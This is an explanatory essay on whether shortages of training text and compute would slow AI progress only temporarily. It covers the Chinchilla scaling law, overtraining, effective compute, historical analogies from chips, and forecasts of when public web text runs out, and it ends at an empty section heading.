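# Data and Compute Bottlenecks in AI Progress: Local Slowdowns and What Could Offset Them

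## How data and compute determine what a language model learns

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. Developers build one by feeding a neural network a vast collection of writing and adjusting the network to improve its predictions. Since about 2020, they have made better models largely by using more text, bigger networks and more computing power (compute). But people have written only so much, and chips, electricity and money are also limited. An input becomes a bottleneck when it is so scarce that adding more of the other inputs helps little. Researchers disagree about whether such a shortage would end the long run of improvement or cause a local slowdown. In a local slowdown, progress falls below its long-run trend and later returns to it, because developers find substitutes or get more out of what they have.

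### Predicting the next token

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) puts one token at about 0.8 of an English word. A model's parameters are the adjustable numbers inside its network, and its size is the number of parameters it has. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model predicts the next token throughout many passages of text, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the right token more probable. An epoch is one full pass through the training data.

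The average error in these predictions is the loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". If each word is one token, and the model gives "really" a probability of 2 percent after "I", "like" 20 percent after "I really", and "chocolate" 1 percent after "I really like", then the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities are 3.91, 1.61 and 4.61. Their average, 3.38, is the loss, in units called nats. This is the same uncertainty as choosing among about 29 equally likely words. A model that gave each correct word twice the probability would have a loss 0.69 lower. Developers measure loss by averaging over a large body of text that they kept out of training. Some authors call the loss log-perplexity.

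After pretraining, most developers use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and an algorithm adjusts it based on how its attempts score. According to Raschka, pretraining supplies the model's knowledge, and the later stages let the model access it.

### Counting compute

Researchers count training compute in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation such as an addition. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, used a rule that has become standard:

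C ≈ 6ND

Training compute is roughly C = 6ND operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. In the forward pass, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2N operations per token. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter, takes about twice as many, or 4N. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud et al., 2022) compared this rule with a detailed operation count for six models and found agreement to within about 10 percent. Some newer models, known as mixtures of experts, route each token through only part of the network, so for them N is the number of parameters active for each token (Epoch AI, *Frontier language models have become much smaller*).

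With compute fixed, then, a developer can have a bigger model or more training text, but not both.

### The Chinchilla law

Hoffmann and colleagues, at DeepMind, wanted to know which to choose. They trained more than 400 models, from about 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on between 5 billion and more than 400 billion tokens, and fitted a formula to the final losses:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that a perfect predictor would still have. Plenty of words can sensibly follow "I really like", so no model can reach zero loss. The second term is the penalty for limited network size, and it shrinks as N grows. The third is the penalty for limited training text. The exponents α and β set how quickly the two penalties shrink. The constants fitted in 2022 were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

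*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) has since superseded those numbers. It recovered 240 of the data points from the colours of a published chart and refitted the formula, which gave E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding the exponents for publication added to the error.

The correction changes the best balance between model size and training text. With C fixed, 1 percent more parameters means about 1 percent less text, so the loss is lowest where a 1 percent increase in either would reduce it by the same amount. This happens when α·A/N^α equals β·B/D^β. DeepMind's own test model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. Under the corrected constants, the two sides are about 0.028 each, so Chinchilla was almost perfectly balanced.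 Under the original constants, they are 0.028 and 0.046, which means the model should have had much more text. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the original constants imply a ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicted DeepMind's other two methods of estimating it. With the corrected fit, all three methods give roughly 20.

The formula also shows how limited data holds back a model. With the corrected constants, Chinchilla's predicted loss is 1.97, of which the size term and the data term contribute about 0.08 each. If the training text stays at 1.4 trillion tokens while the model grows without limit, only the size term disappears, so the loss never falls below 1.89. Halving the data term takes almost seven times as much text.

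Training is compute-optimal when the balance between model size and training text gives the lowest loss for the compute used. Kaplan and colleagues estimated in 2020 that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times the tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues later found that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. They traced part of the disagreement to the earlier team's use of one learning-rate schedule (the plan for how large each adjustment should be) for runs of every length, which understated how well short runs could do. Their model, Chinchilla, used the same compute as DeepMind's previous model, Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters but was trained on more than four times the text, and it scored 67.6 percent on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, against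 Gopher's 60.0. If the 2020 estimate had been right, the need for text would grow so slowly that running out would be a distant concern.

A training run of 10^26 FLOP would use between two and three times the compute Meta used for Llama 3 405B, one of the largest openly released models. At 20 tokens per parameter, D = 20N, so C = 6ND = 120N², which gives about 0.9 trillion parameters and 18 trillion tokens. Because C grows with the square of N, using 100 times as much compute raises both figures only tenfold, to about 9 trillion parameters and 180 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues estimate the usable stock of public text at around 300 trillion tokens.

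### How far the fit extrapolates

Forecasters routinely extrapolate this formula well beyond the training runs it was fitted to, where it is less certain than it looks. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of training runs and searched for other constants that match the data at least as well as the standard fit. At 300 times the compute of the largest run, the most optimistic and most pessimistic of these fits differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach a given loss, and the data gave no reason to prefer either.

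Scaling-law fits can be unreliable partly because of how researchers choose their training runs. If every model has the same number of tokens per parameter, size and data rise together, and researchers cannot separate their effects on the loss. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (Kricheli, Reid and colleagues, 2026) proves this for four common formulas and confirms it in experiments, though only on tiny models of 5 to 77 million parameters. The fitting method can also introduce errors. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) finds that a popular shortcut overstates the compute-optimal token count by about 60 percent on Meta's Llama 3 data. However, training on that many tokens would waste only 6.5 percent of the training budget, because the loss changes little near the optimum.

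Other evidence points the other way. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that DeepMind's published parameter counts differed by up to 15 percent from those a standard formula gives. They refitted the law with three different counts, and the best ratio stayed near 20 each time. Marin, an open model-building community, also registered a forecast of a 10^23 FLOP model's final loss before training it. The forecast was within 0.2 percent and was based on runs that used 300 times less compute, according to Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*. That accuracy is due more to Marin's method than to the Chinchilla formula. *Meta Models* (2026) reports that on seven of Marin's larger runs, the team's own forecast missed by 0.018 nats on average, while a plain Chinchilla fit missed by 0.149. The Chinchilla error is about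 as large as the formula's whole reducible loss in the example above, although the test text was different. The rough rule that the amount of text needed grows with the square root of compute seems safer than any specific loss prediction for 10^28 FLOP.

*Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) points to flaws in the formula's form. The formula puts no upper limit on loss, so the predicted loss goes to infinity as the data shrinks, whereas the actual loss would level off at that of random guessing. It cannot represent overfitting, where a large network memorises a small dataset and gets worse on new text. It also does not distinguish new tokens from repeated ones, although a developer short of text will reuse it. Experiments on repetition have produced separate formulas.

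### Why developers overtrain

The ratio of 20 gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but it leaves out the compute needed to run the model afterwards. The model takes about 2N operations to produce every token, so developers often train a smaller model on more text than is compute-optimal, a practice called overtraining.

Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP to train. Under the corrected Chinchilla constants, a compute-optimal model could reach the same loss with about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, but it would have 33 billion parameters and need four times as much compute to run. The smaller model uses less compute in total once users have generated about 12 trillion tokens with it. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) describes this kind of break-even volume in general terms: a model that takes more compute to train but less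 to serve is the better choice only above that volume.

The 12 trillion figure is probably too low. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) reports that model quality keeps improving as the ratio rises towards 10,000 tokens per parameter, but that the fitted law exaggerates the benefit of extra text in such data-heavy runs. However, *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) finds that overtraining is even more worthwhile when a model samples many answers to each question, because each sample takes additional compute to generate.

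The ratios below come from *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Hoffmann and colleagues, Epoch AI's *training tokens per parameter*, and *Foundations of the Scaling Law*.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | about 1 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | about 2 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
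| Nemotron-4 340B | 340 billion | 9 trillion | 26 |
| Qwen2-72B | 73 billion | 7 trillion | 96 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,875 |

Small models depart furthest from the rule. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026) includes a survey of 257 models, in which the median ratio of training tokens to parameters is 6,800 for models below 1 billion parameters, 1,040 from 1 to 10 billion, and 210 from 10 to 100 billion. For mixture-of-experts models, the median is 1,640 tokens per active parameter. Czech and colleagues say that developers still often train the largest models in frontier families near the compute-optimal point. But Villalobos and colleagues calculate that a developer might profitably exceed the compute-optimal ratio by up to 100 times, depending on how demand responds to quality.

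Overtraining makes a text shortage happen sooner. At 200 tokens per parameter, ten times the compute-optimal ratio, the 10^26 FLOP run would need 58 trillion tokens instead of 18 trillion.

### Effective compute and measures of capability

The constants in the Chinchilla law hold for one training recipe. A better architecture or cleaner data lowers the loss at the same training compute. Researchers express such gains as algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little compute is needed to reach a given level of performance. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference year. If this year's methods need 10^25 FLOP to match what took 3 × 10^25 FLOP in the reference year, the gain is threefold, and a run of 10^26 FLOP counts as 3 × 10^26 FLOP of effective compute. Effective compute can keep growing even when the supply of chips does not grow,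 as long as the methods improve.

Loss is a poor way to compare different companies' models because it depends on the test text and on how each developer splits text into tokens. It also measures how well a model predicts text, while most users care whether it can do a task. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, measure that directly, but the best models soon score near 100 percent, and their scores are then too close to distinguish them.

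The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, gets round this by combining many benchmarks into one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Each model gets one capability number and each benchmark one difficulty number. A model's expected score rises along an S-shaped curve as its capability increases relative to the benchmark's difficulty, and it is 50 percent (on a benchmark scored from 0 to 100) when the two are equal. The researchers estimated these numbers from 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They acknowledge that one number cannot really capture a model's abilities. Claude models, for instance, did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images. A gap of 8 ECI points is similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, according to Epoch AI's *The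 Epoch Brief* (2026).

The other common measure is the time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. It is the length, in human working time, of the tasks that a model completes at a set success rate. A two-hour horizon at 50 percent means the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. Ho and colleagues found that their capability score closely tracks the logarithm of the time horizon (R² = 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit). On their original scale, a gain of 0.55, roughly the step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5, corresponds to a horizon 7.6 times as long. Linear growth in the ECI therefore corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon, and a slowdown would appear as a flatter ECI line and a longer doubling time for the horizon.

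## The argument that a bottleneck slows progress only for a while

A flatter ECI line would not show how long a slowdown would last, because a local slowdown and a lasting limit can look much the same in the first months. Under a lasting limit, nobody finds a way around the shortage at a price anyone will pay, so growth stays low or stops.

The argument that a shortage of text or chips would cause only a local slowdown has four premises:

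1. Progress has several inputs, such as text, compute and research into better methods.
2. These inputs can partly replace one another.
3. When an input becomes scarce, developers move money and research towards it or towards its substitutes.
4. A substitute arrives before the trend is lost.

Villalobos and colleagues made this argument about text data in 2024. They named three likely substitutes: synthetic data (training text that a model writes), other kinds of data such as images and video, and methods that learn more from each token. Leading AI companies were then spending far more on compute than on data, and they thought a text shortage would reverse this. They could not predict which innovations would work, but wrote, "we expect such efforts to succeed". Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a report that Google DeepMind commissioned, concludes that finding enough data may be hard but synthetic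 and non-text data should solve the problem.

The blogger Scott Alexander goes further in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026). If scaling stalls, he expects a few months of confusion while developers try out ideas they already have. He thinks one of these will work and scaling will resume from where it stopped. He was answering sceptics such as the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus, who think language models are the wrong route to human-level AI. Others have left the question open. When developers were slow to release much bigger models in 2024, Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor wrote in *Is AI progress slowing down?* that scaling might have reached its limit, or that the companies might be having temporary trouble.

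Few people dispute that progress has several inputs. The harder questions are how far one input can replace another, and how soon.

### How far substitutes stretch

A developer who has used all the available text can still make the model bigger. Villalobos and colleagues calculated how much this would help with the text fixed at 300 trillion tokens. At best, it would match the gain from about 100 times more compute in balanced training, and then improvement would level off. If compute grows fourfold a year, a 100-fold increase takes a little over three years. Bigger models can therefore delay the slowdown for a while, but they cost more to run.

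Developers can also make up for scarce text by using compute to generate more. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, learned to reason through RL. According to an estimate cited by Epoch AI, this training started from tens of millions of tokens of human-made problems with checkable answers and produced trillions of tokens of the model's own attempts. But synthetic data takes compute to generate as well as to train on, so it helps much less if text and chips run short together than if only text does.

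Scarcity probably does attract investment, but spreading that money over many alternatives may slow each one down. Sood, James and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, studied 25 technologies in six markets over several decades. As the number of competing technologies in a market rose, performance improved in smaller steps and less often. This fits one of their hypotheses, that rivals divide up a limited pool of money and researchers.

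The weakest part of Alexander's version is the estimate of a "few months". He also points out that developers will not risk a new approach while language models keep improving with scale, so the alternatives could still be undeveloped when developers need them. His own method of estimating waiting times gives a much longer wait. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something of unknown lifespan will probably last about as long again as it already has. If the last big advance came *a* years ago, the chance of waiting more than *t* further years for the next is a/(a + t). The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, was nine years old when he wrote. The rule therefore gives a 25 percent chance of an equally large advance within three years, which is the figure he uses, but only a 10 percent chance within one year and a 50 percent chance of waiting more than nine.

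Alexander thinks the wait would be shorter than this, because the number of AI researchers has grown very fast and AI systems will soon add to it. He also expects developers to scale up a new invention quickly, since they already have the data centres. Both points are reasonable, but a stall of only a few months still requires a substitute that is nearly ready when the shortage begins. That is more plausible for synthetic data, which developers already use, than for a replacement for the transformer.

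### What happened when processors stopped getting faster

People who expect a local slowdown often point to computer chips. For decades, each new generation of chips had transistors about 30 percent shorter and narrower. Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues (2013), in *Power Challenges May End the Multicore Era*, explain that twice as many transistors therefore fitted in the same area, ran about 40 percent faster, and used half the power each, so the chip as a whole needed no more power than before. This pattern, Dennard scaling, relied on lowering the voltage each time. Eventually lower voltages made the transistors leak too much current. Power per transistor stopped falling fast enough, and clock speeds levelled off in the mid-2000s. From 2004, manufacturers began putting more processor cores on each chip instead.

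Whether the trend survived depends on what one measures. Transistor counts kept rising, but growth in the speed of a single processor slowed from 50 percent a year at its peak to 25, then 12, then 3.5 percent, according to figures from Cadence, a chip-design software company. Doubling the speed takes less than two years at the peak rate and about 20 years at the lowest. In a 2020 talk reported by Data Center Knowledge, former Intel Fellow Shekhar Borkar argued that the various measures of a chip improve at different rates but all still improve. *Scaling laws and likely limits to AI* argues that choosing the metric is a basic difficulty in any claim about whether a trend continues.

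Extra cores were an incomplete substitute because they only speed up work that can run in parallel. If a tenth of a program has to run in sequence, no number of cores can make it more than ten times faster. Power limits could also force a chip to keep some of its cores switched off. Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues modelled the decade from 2008 using programs well suited to many cores. They projected a total speedup of 3.7 times under realistic assumptions and 7.9 times under optimistic ones. If performance had doubled with each of the five expected chip generations, the speedup would have been 32 times.

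AI benefited more from this change than most software did, because much of the arithmetic in a neural network can run in parallel. According to Epoch AI, the training compute of frontier models has grown since 2018 mainly because developers used more chips at once, and faster chips contributed less. Parallel computing therefore worked as a substitute, but developers had to pay for the extra chips.

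### Chains of S-curves

The chip story is one case of a more general idea. A technology often improves along an S-curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears its limits. If a new technology takes over each time progress in the old one slows, the overlapping curves can form one long upward trend. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argued that computing had grown this way since before the microchip, and that another technology would take over when chips reached their limits.

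The simplest S-curve, the logistic, shows why these limits are hard to see coming. If *y* is the current level, *K* the ceiling and *r* the initial growth rate, then the growth rate at any moment is

r(1 − y/K)

The growth rate is still 99 percent of its starting value at 1 percent of the ceiling, and 90 percent at 10 percent of the ceiling, when only a little over three doublings remain. A smooth record of exponential growth is therefore weak evidence that the ceiling is far away. Knowing that every S-curve flattens also does not help predict when one will.

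Alexander gives examples of both mistakes in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026). Energy forecasters predicted year after year that solar installations would level off, but installations kept growing. The airspeed record, however, rose through three or four generations of engine to about 3,500 km/h and has stayed there because nobody had enough economic reason to build the faster aircraft that engineers could imagine.

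People who describe overlapping S-curves usually leave out cases like this one because they tend to choose examples from technologies that are still improving. The 25 technologies that Sood and colleagues studied are a better sample, although all of them had reached the market. Their performance improved in irregular steps separated by waits, and a model based on that pattern predicted it better than the standard S-curves did. Moore's law, the doubling of transistors per chip about every two years, did not hold for all the technologies even within a single market. So technologies often stall and then recover, but these data don't show that the next step will arrive on schedule.

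### The rising cost of staying on trend

Even a trend that survives can become much more expensive. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, found that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They treat growth as a product:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

Chip density grew at a steady 35 percent a year while the number of researchers rose 18-fold, so each researcher's contribution must have fallen 18-fold. In the 2017 working paper, the economists counted researchers by dividing the industry's research spending by the wages of skilled workers. Research productivity fell by 6.8 percent a year between 1971 and 2014, halving about every ten years. The size of the fall depends on which spending counts as chip research, but even the most conservative measure for the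 whole industry shows an eightfold fall.

On the chain-of-S-curves view, each technology gets harder to improve, and growth comes from inventing new ones. Bloom and colleagues tested this by looking at the whole US economy, where any gains from new technologies should show up. Research effort had grown 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth had drifted down slightly, so research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41. New inventions kept growth going, but only with far more research.

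Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to saying that doubling chip density has become "harder". Chips were by then more than 30 million times as dense as in the early 1970s, so one more doubling adds vastly more density than an early one did, and unsurprisingly takes more people. The objection to the word is fair, but a doubling still takes more people than it used to, and anyone who forecasts AI progress by extending an exponential trend is assuming that somebody will fund the next doubling.

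Moore's law also held for decades while the cost of sustaining it rose, because the industry grew too. AI progress could continue in a similar way for as long as spending and the number of researchers keep growing. Once miniaturisation ends, computing will have to rely more on better software, algorithms and hardware design. *There's Plenty of Room at the Top* (2020) predicts that the gains from these will be substantial but "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic", with diminishing returns.

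### A worked example

Some arithmetic shows how much a substitute would have to do. Suppose training compute grows fourfold a year, about its rate since 2010 according to Epoch AI, and algorithmic efficiency grows threefold. Effective compute then grows 12-fold a year (4 × 3). The efficiency figure is a round number, and measured rates vary a good deal.

Now suppose that a shortage of chips or power cuts compute growth to twofold a year, so that effective compute grows sixfold instead of twelvefold. Capability tends to rise by a similar amount each time effective compute multiplies by the same factor, so progress is better measured by the logarithm of that growth. The logarithm of 6 is 72 percent of the logarithm of 12, so progress slows by 28 percent rather than half. A 100-fold gain in effective compute would take about 2.6 years instead of 1.9.

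If efficiency grew sixfold a year, it would make up the whole loss, because 2 × 6 is also 12. On the logarithmic scale, methods would have to improve 63 percent faster. By Bloom and colleagues' accounting, that would require 63 percent more research effort if research productivity stayed the same, and more if it fell.

All of this assumes that efficiency gains do not depend on compute. They probably do to some extent, because researchers need chips to test their ideas, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that new algorithms rely on growing compute. Estimates of the strength of this dependence vary widely. If efficiency gains depend entirely on compute, halving the logarithmic growth of compute also halves that of efficiency, which drops from threefold a year to about 1.7-fold. Effective compute then grows only 3.5-fold a year, and progress slows by 50 percent, because the chip shortage also slows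 the efficiency gains that could have offset it.

| Case | Compute growth per year | Efficiency growth per year | Effective compute growth per year | Slowdown (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original trend | 4x | 3x | 12x | none |
| Less compute, efficiency unaffected | 2x | 3x | 6x | 28% |
| Less compute, efficiency makes up the loss | 2x | 6x | 12x | none |
| Less compute, half of efficiency growth depends on it | 2x | 2.3x | 4.6x | 39% |
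| Less compute, all efficiency growth depends on it | 2x | 1.7x | 3.5x | 50% |

In the same example, growth can return to its old rate without making up the lost time. Suppose the shortage lasts three years and then compute growth returns to fourfold. If efficiency was unaffected, effective compute is one-eighth of what it would have been, which puts progress about ten months behind. If efficiency depended entirely on compute, the delay is a year and a half. Returning to the original trend would take a period of faster growth. Alexander's claim that scaling would resume from where it left off is about the growth rate, so it is compatible with a permanent delay.

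### Telling a local slowdown from a lasting one

The four premises do not determine how long a stall lasts, and past stalls have been both short, as with processors, and long, as with aircraft. Measuring a few things during a slowdown would be more informative than the premises or these examples.

One question is whether models still perform as well as their inputs predict. Epoch AI points out that people use "hitting a wall" to mean different things. Some mean that chips, power and text have become harder to get, although training works as well as ever. More supply would end that kind of slowdown. Others mean that loss has stopped following the scaling laws, or that lower loss no longer brings the expected gains on useful tasks. If that happened while every input was plentiful, more supply would not help much, and developers would need a different method.

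The shape of the slowdown is weaker evidence. *Two contrasting models of intelligence and future growth* argues that a technology nearing its ceiling should slow down gradually. An abrupt slowdown just after chip deliveries fell would therefore suggest a shortage. But most of the slowing on a logistic curve comes in the last few doublings, which can look abrupt when a technology is doubling every few months. A shortage can also build up gradually.

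Efficiency growth in the years after compute slowed would be more informative. In the worked example, a rise from threefold towards sixfold would mean that better methods were making up for the missing chips, while a fall towards 1.7-fold would mean that the shortage was holding back research as well. But if efficiency growth held up only because developers doubled their research spending every year, it would last only as long as they could afford to keep doing so.

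Finally, a substitute has to keep producing gains. Epoch AI estimates that training datasets for general-purpose models have recently grown 2.7-fold a year. At that rate, a new method that cut the need for text by two-thirds would delay a shortage by about 13 months, and developers would then need another gain of the same size.

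## Forecasts of when public text runs out

How soon developers need a substitute for human text depends on how much text exists and how fast training runs use it up. Villalobos and colleagues published the best-known forecast in 2022 and revised it in 2024. They estimated how much text people have put on the public web and projected that training datasets would probably grow to that size in 2028.

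### Counting the web

The estimate begins with the number of pages in Google's index, which outsiders have to infer. The researchers measured how common certain words are in a large sample of web pages, then looked at how many results Google reported for 100 of those words. If a word appears on 1 percent of the sampled pages and Google reports 2.5 billion results, the index should hold about 250 billion pages. That was their median estimate, with a 95 percent interval from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text and a token takes up about 4 bytes, so the raw stock is roughly

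250 billion × 7,000 / 4 ≈ 440 trillion tokens

The paper gives 510 trillion instead, because the researchers gave each quantity a range, ran a simulation and reported the median.

Much of this text is useless for training. One experiment the paper cites got its best results from a tenth of the raw text, while another threw out only about 30 percent at the filtering stage. The paper estimates that 10 to 40 percent of the text is usable after duplicates are removed. If a fifth is usable, 510 trillion tokens would yield about 100 trillion for training.

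Villalobos and colleagues then accounted for training on the same text more than once. Earlier experiments suggested that this could make a dataset worth at most 3 to 15 times its size. The team lowered the top of that range to 5 because reaching 15 would take a wasteful number of epochs. They estimated an effective stock of around 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The 300 trillion figure represents roughly 100 trillion tokens of distinct text, which developers would use several times.

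Educating Silicon's *How much LLM training data is there in the limit* (2024) gives a similar estimate. It suggests that a determined developer might collect 40 to 90 trillion tokens of good English text. About 45 percent of the pages in Common Crawl, a free archive of the web, are in English, so 100 trillion usable tokens in all languages would include about 45 trillion in English. But the language shares are uncertain. One observatory puts English at only 20 percent of web content. If that is right, the archive underrepresents other languages, and the true stock could be up to 2.25 times larger.

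### Projecting demand

Villalobos and colleagues forecast demand for training data by averaging two projections. The first extends the past trend. Across about 80 language models from 2010 to 2024, dataset size grew 2.4-fold a year, and the largest datasets had reached about 10 trillion tokens by 2024. At that rate, the largest would pass 1,000 trillion tokens by the end of the decade.

The second projection starts from compute. With 20 tokens per parameter, the rule C = 6ND gives

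D = √(20C/6)

The researchers took future values of training compute, C, from an earlier forecast that allows for limits on spending and hardware. That forecast follows the historical trend until about 2030 and then slows down. When they gave the two projections equal weight, the median date for using the whole stock was 2028, with an 80 percent interval of 2026 to 2032. A training run that used the whole stock would take about 5 × 10^28 FLOP.

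Overtraining at r times the Chinchilla ratio requires √r times as much text for the same compute. A factor of 5 multiplies demand by about 2.2, and a factor of 100 multiplies it by 10. If demand doubles every year, text runs out a little over one year sooner at 5x and a little over three years sooner at 100x. The published dates of 2027 for 5x and 2025 for 100x fit this arithmetic.

### Why a bigger stock buys little time

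With compute growing about fourfold a year, the square-root rule implies that demand for text roughly doubles each year. Supply grows much more slowly. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) puts web growth at 3% a year, a rate that would double the stock in about 23 years. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) cites Common Crawl's statistics as evidence that growth is roughly linear.

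The web's growth rate is hard to measure. Villalobos and colleagues found that Google's index had stayed about the same size for a decade, perhaps because old pages vanish as fast as new ones appear, or because Google drops the least useful ones. They assumed the web grows by 0 to 10 percent a year. Even 10 percent is far below the 100 percent annual growth in demand for training text, and hiring writers can't close the gap. They calculated that 10 million people typing eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

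Exponential demand also makes the forecast less sensitive to errors in the estimated stock. If the true stock is 1,000 trillion tokens rather than 300 trillion, the date is only 1.7 years later. A stock of 100 trillion would bring it forward by about as much. The forecast is more sensitive to the growth of compute. If that slowed to twofold a year, demand for text would grow only 1.4-fold a year, and each doubling would take two years instead of one.

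### How the forecast has done so far

In the 2022 version, high-quality text was forecast to run out by 2024 (although PBS's *AI gold rush for chatbot training data could run out of human-written* gave the cutoff as 2026). That version counted about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text, assuming an even mix of web pages and curated sources such as books and scientific papers. Other researchers then found that carefully filtered web text could do better than curated collections, which raised the estimate fivefold. Evidence that models can learn from several epochs added another factor of two to five. Together these changes multiply the stock by 10 to 25. With demand doubling every year, that adds 3.3 to 4.6 years, which is consistent with the forecast's four-year shift.

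The first forecast came true in the sense that training sets had passed the 10 trillion token mark by spring 2024, when Databricks released DBRX, trained on 12 trillion tokens, and Meta released Llama 3, trained on 15 trillion. Crossing that mark had little effect because the definition of good text had been too narrow. The revised forecast could have the same weakness, since its range of 10 to 40 percent for usable text is based on 2023 filters.

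It is too early to say whether the 2028 forecast is right, but the projections can be compared with what developers have disclosed. Growing 2.4-fold a year, 10 trillion tokens in 2024 would become 24 trillion in 2025 and 58 trillion in 2026. The figures below come from *Synthetic pretraining tracker*, a table of quotations from developers' reports, and from *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), Willison's *Inkling* (2026), and *Motif 3* (2026).

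| Model | Year | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 15.6 trillion |
| Qwen3 | 2025 | 36 trillion |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2025 | about 40 trillion, including images |
| GLM-5 | 2026 | 28.5 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 33 trillion |
| Inkling | 2026 | 45 trillion, including images, audio and video |
| Motif 3 | 2026 | 12.5 trillion |

The 2025 figures were ahead of the trend and the 2026 figures are behind it. None of the text datasets from 2026 is larger than Qwen3's. That could be an early sign of scarcity, but these figures all come from models with downloadable weights, whose developers mostly have less compute than the leading companies. By Epoch AI's figures, training the largest Qwen3 model took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the compute used for xAI's Grok 4, the largest known run. A developer with so little compute gains more from additional compute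 than from more text. The leading companies, which would run short of text first, generally don't publish the size of their datasets.

The totals are also a poor measure of how much distinct human text was used. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, audited the documentation of 41 model releases. Of the 27 that offered weights but not full training materials, 23 adequately documented dataset size, and none adequately broke the data down by subject area. Some of the tokens are repeats and some are synthetic. Models wrote more than 8 trillion of the tokens in one 17-trillion-token dataset, according to *Synthetic pretraining tracker*. Token counts also depend on the tokenizer. *Motif 3* used one that packs several words into one token, and its 12.5 trillion tokens would come to more than 15 trillion with other tokenizers.

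Training compute provides another check on the forecast. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, and that training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. A run that used up the stock of public text would need 100 times as much compute as Grok 4. Reaching that size would take 2.9 years at fivefold annual growth and 3.3 years at fourfold, so either rate gives a date in 2028. This supports the forecast's estimate of demand only if compute keeps growing, and it assumes 20 tokens per parameter. At 2,000 tokens per parameter, a run the size of Grok 4 would already need about 400 trillion tokens. No developer has disclosed using close to that many, so the scenario in which text ran out in 2025 probably did not happen.

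### Claims that data has already peaked

Some prominent people in AI have said that the shortage has already arrived. At the NeurIPS conference in December 2024, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever said that the field had reached "peak data". He argued that pretraining in its current form would end because there is only one internet. In January 2025, xAI founder Elon Musk said that developers had used up essentially all human knowledge for training during 2024, and that synthetic data was the way forward.

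Neither Sutskever nor Musk gave figures. Sutskever's point about a single, slow-growing internet agrees with the growth rates above. Musk's claim is much harder to reconcile with the estimates, because the largest disclosed datasets of 2024 held under 20 trillion tokens.

He may have meant the text that is easy to get. Common Crawl holds about 130 trillion raw tokens, a quarter of the estimate for the whole indexed web. If 10 to 40 percent is usable, that leaves 13 to 52 trillion tokens of distinct text, and the datasets in the table fall almost entirely in that range. A developer who relied on Common Crawl could well have used up its best text by 2025. To train on more tokens, the developer would have to crawl the rest of the web, filter less strictly, or repeat more of the same text.

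### Text that exists but is hard to get

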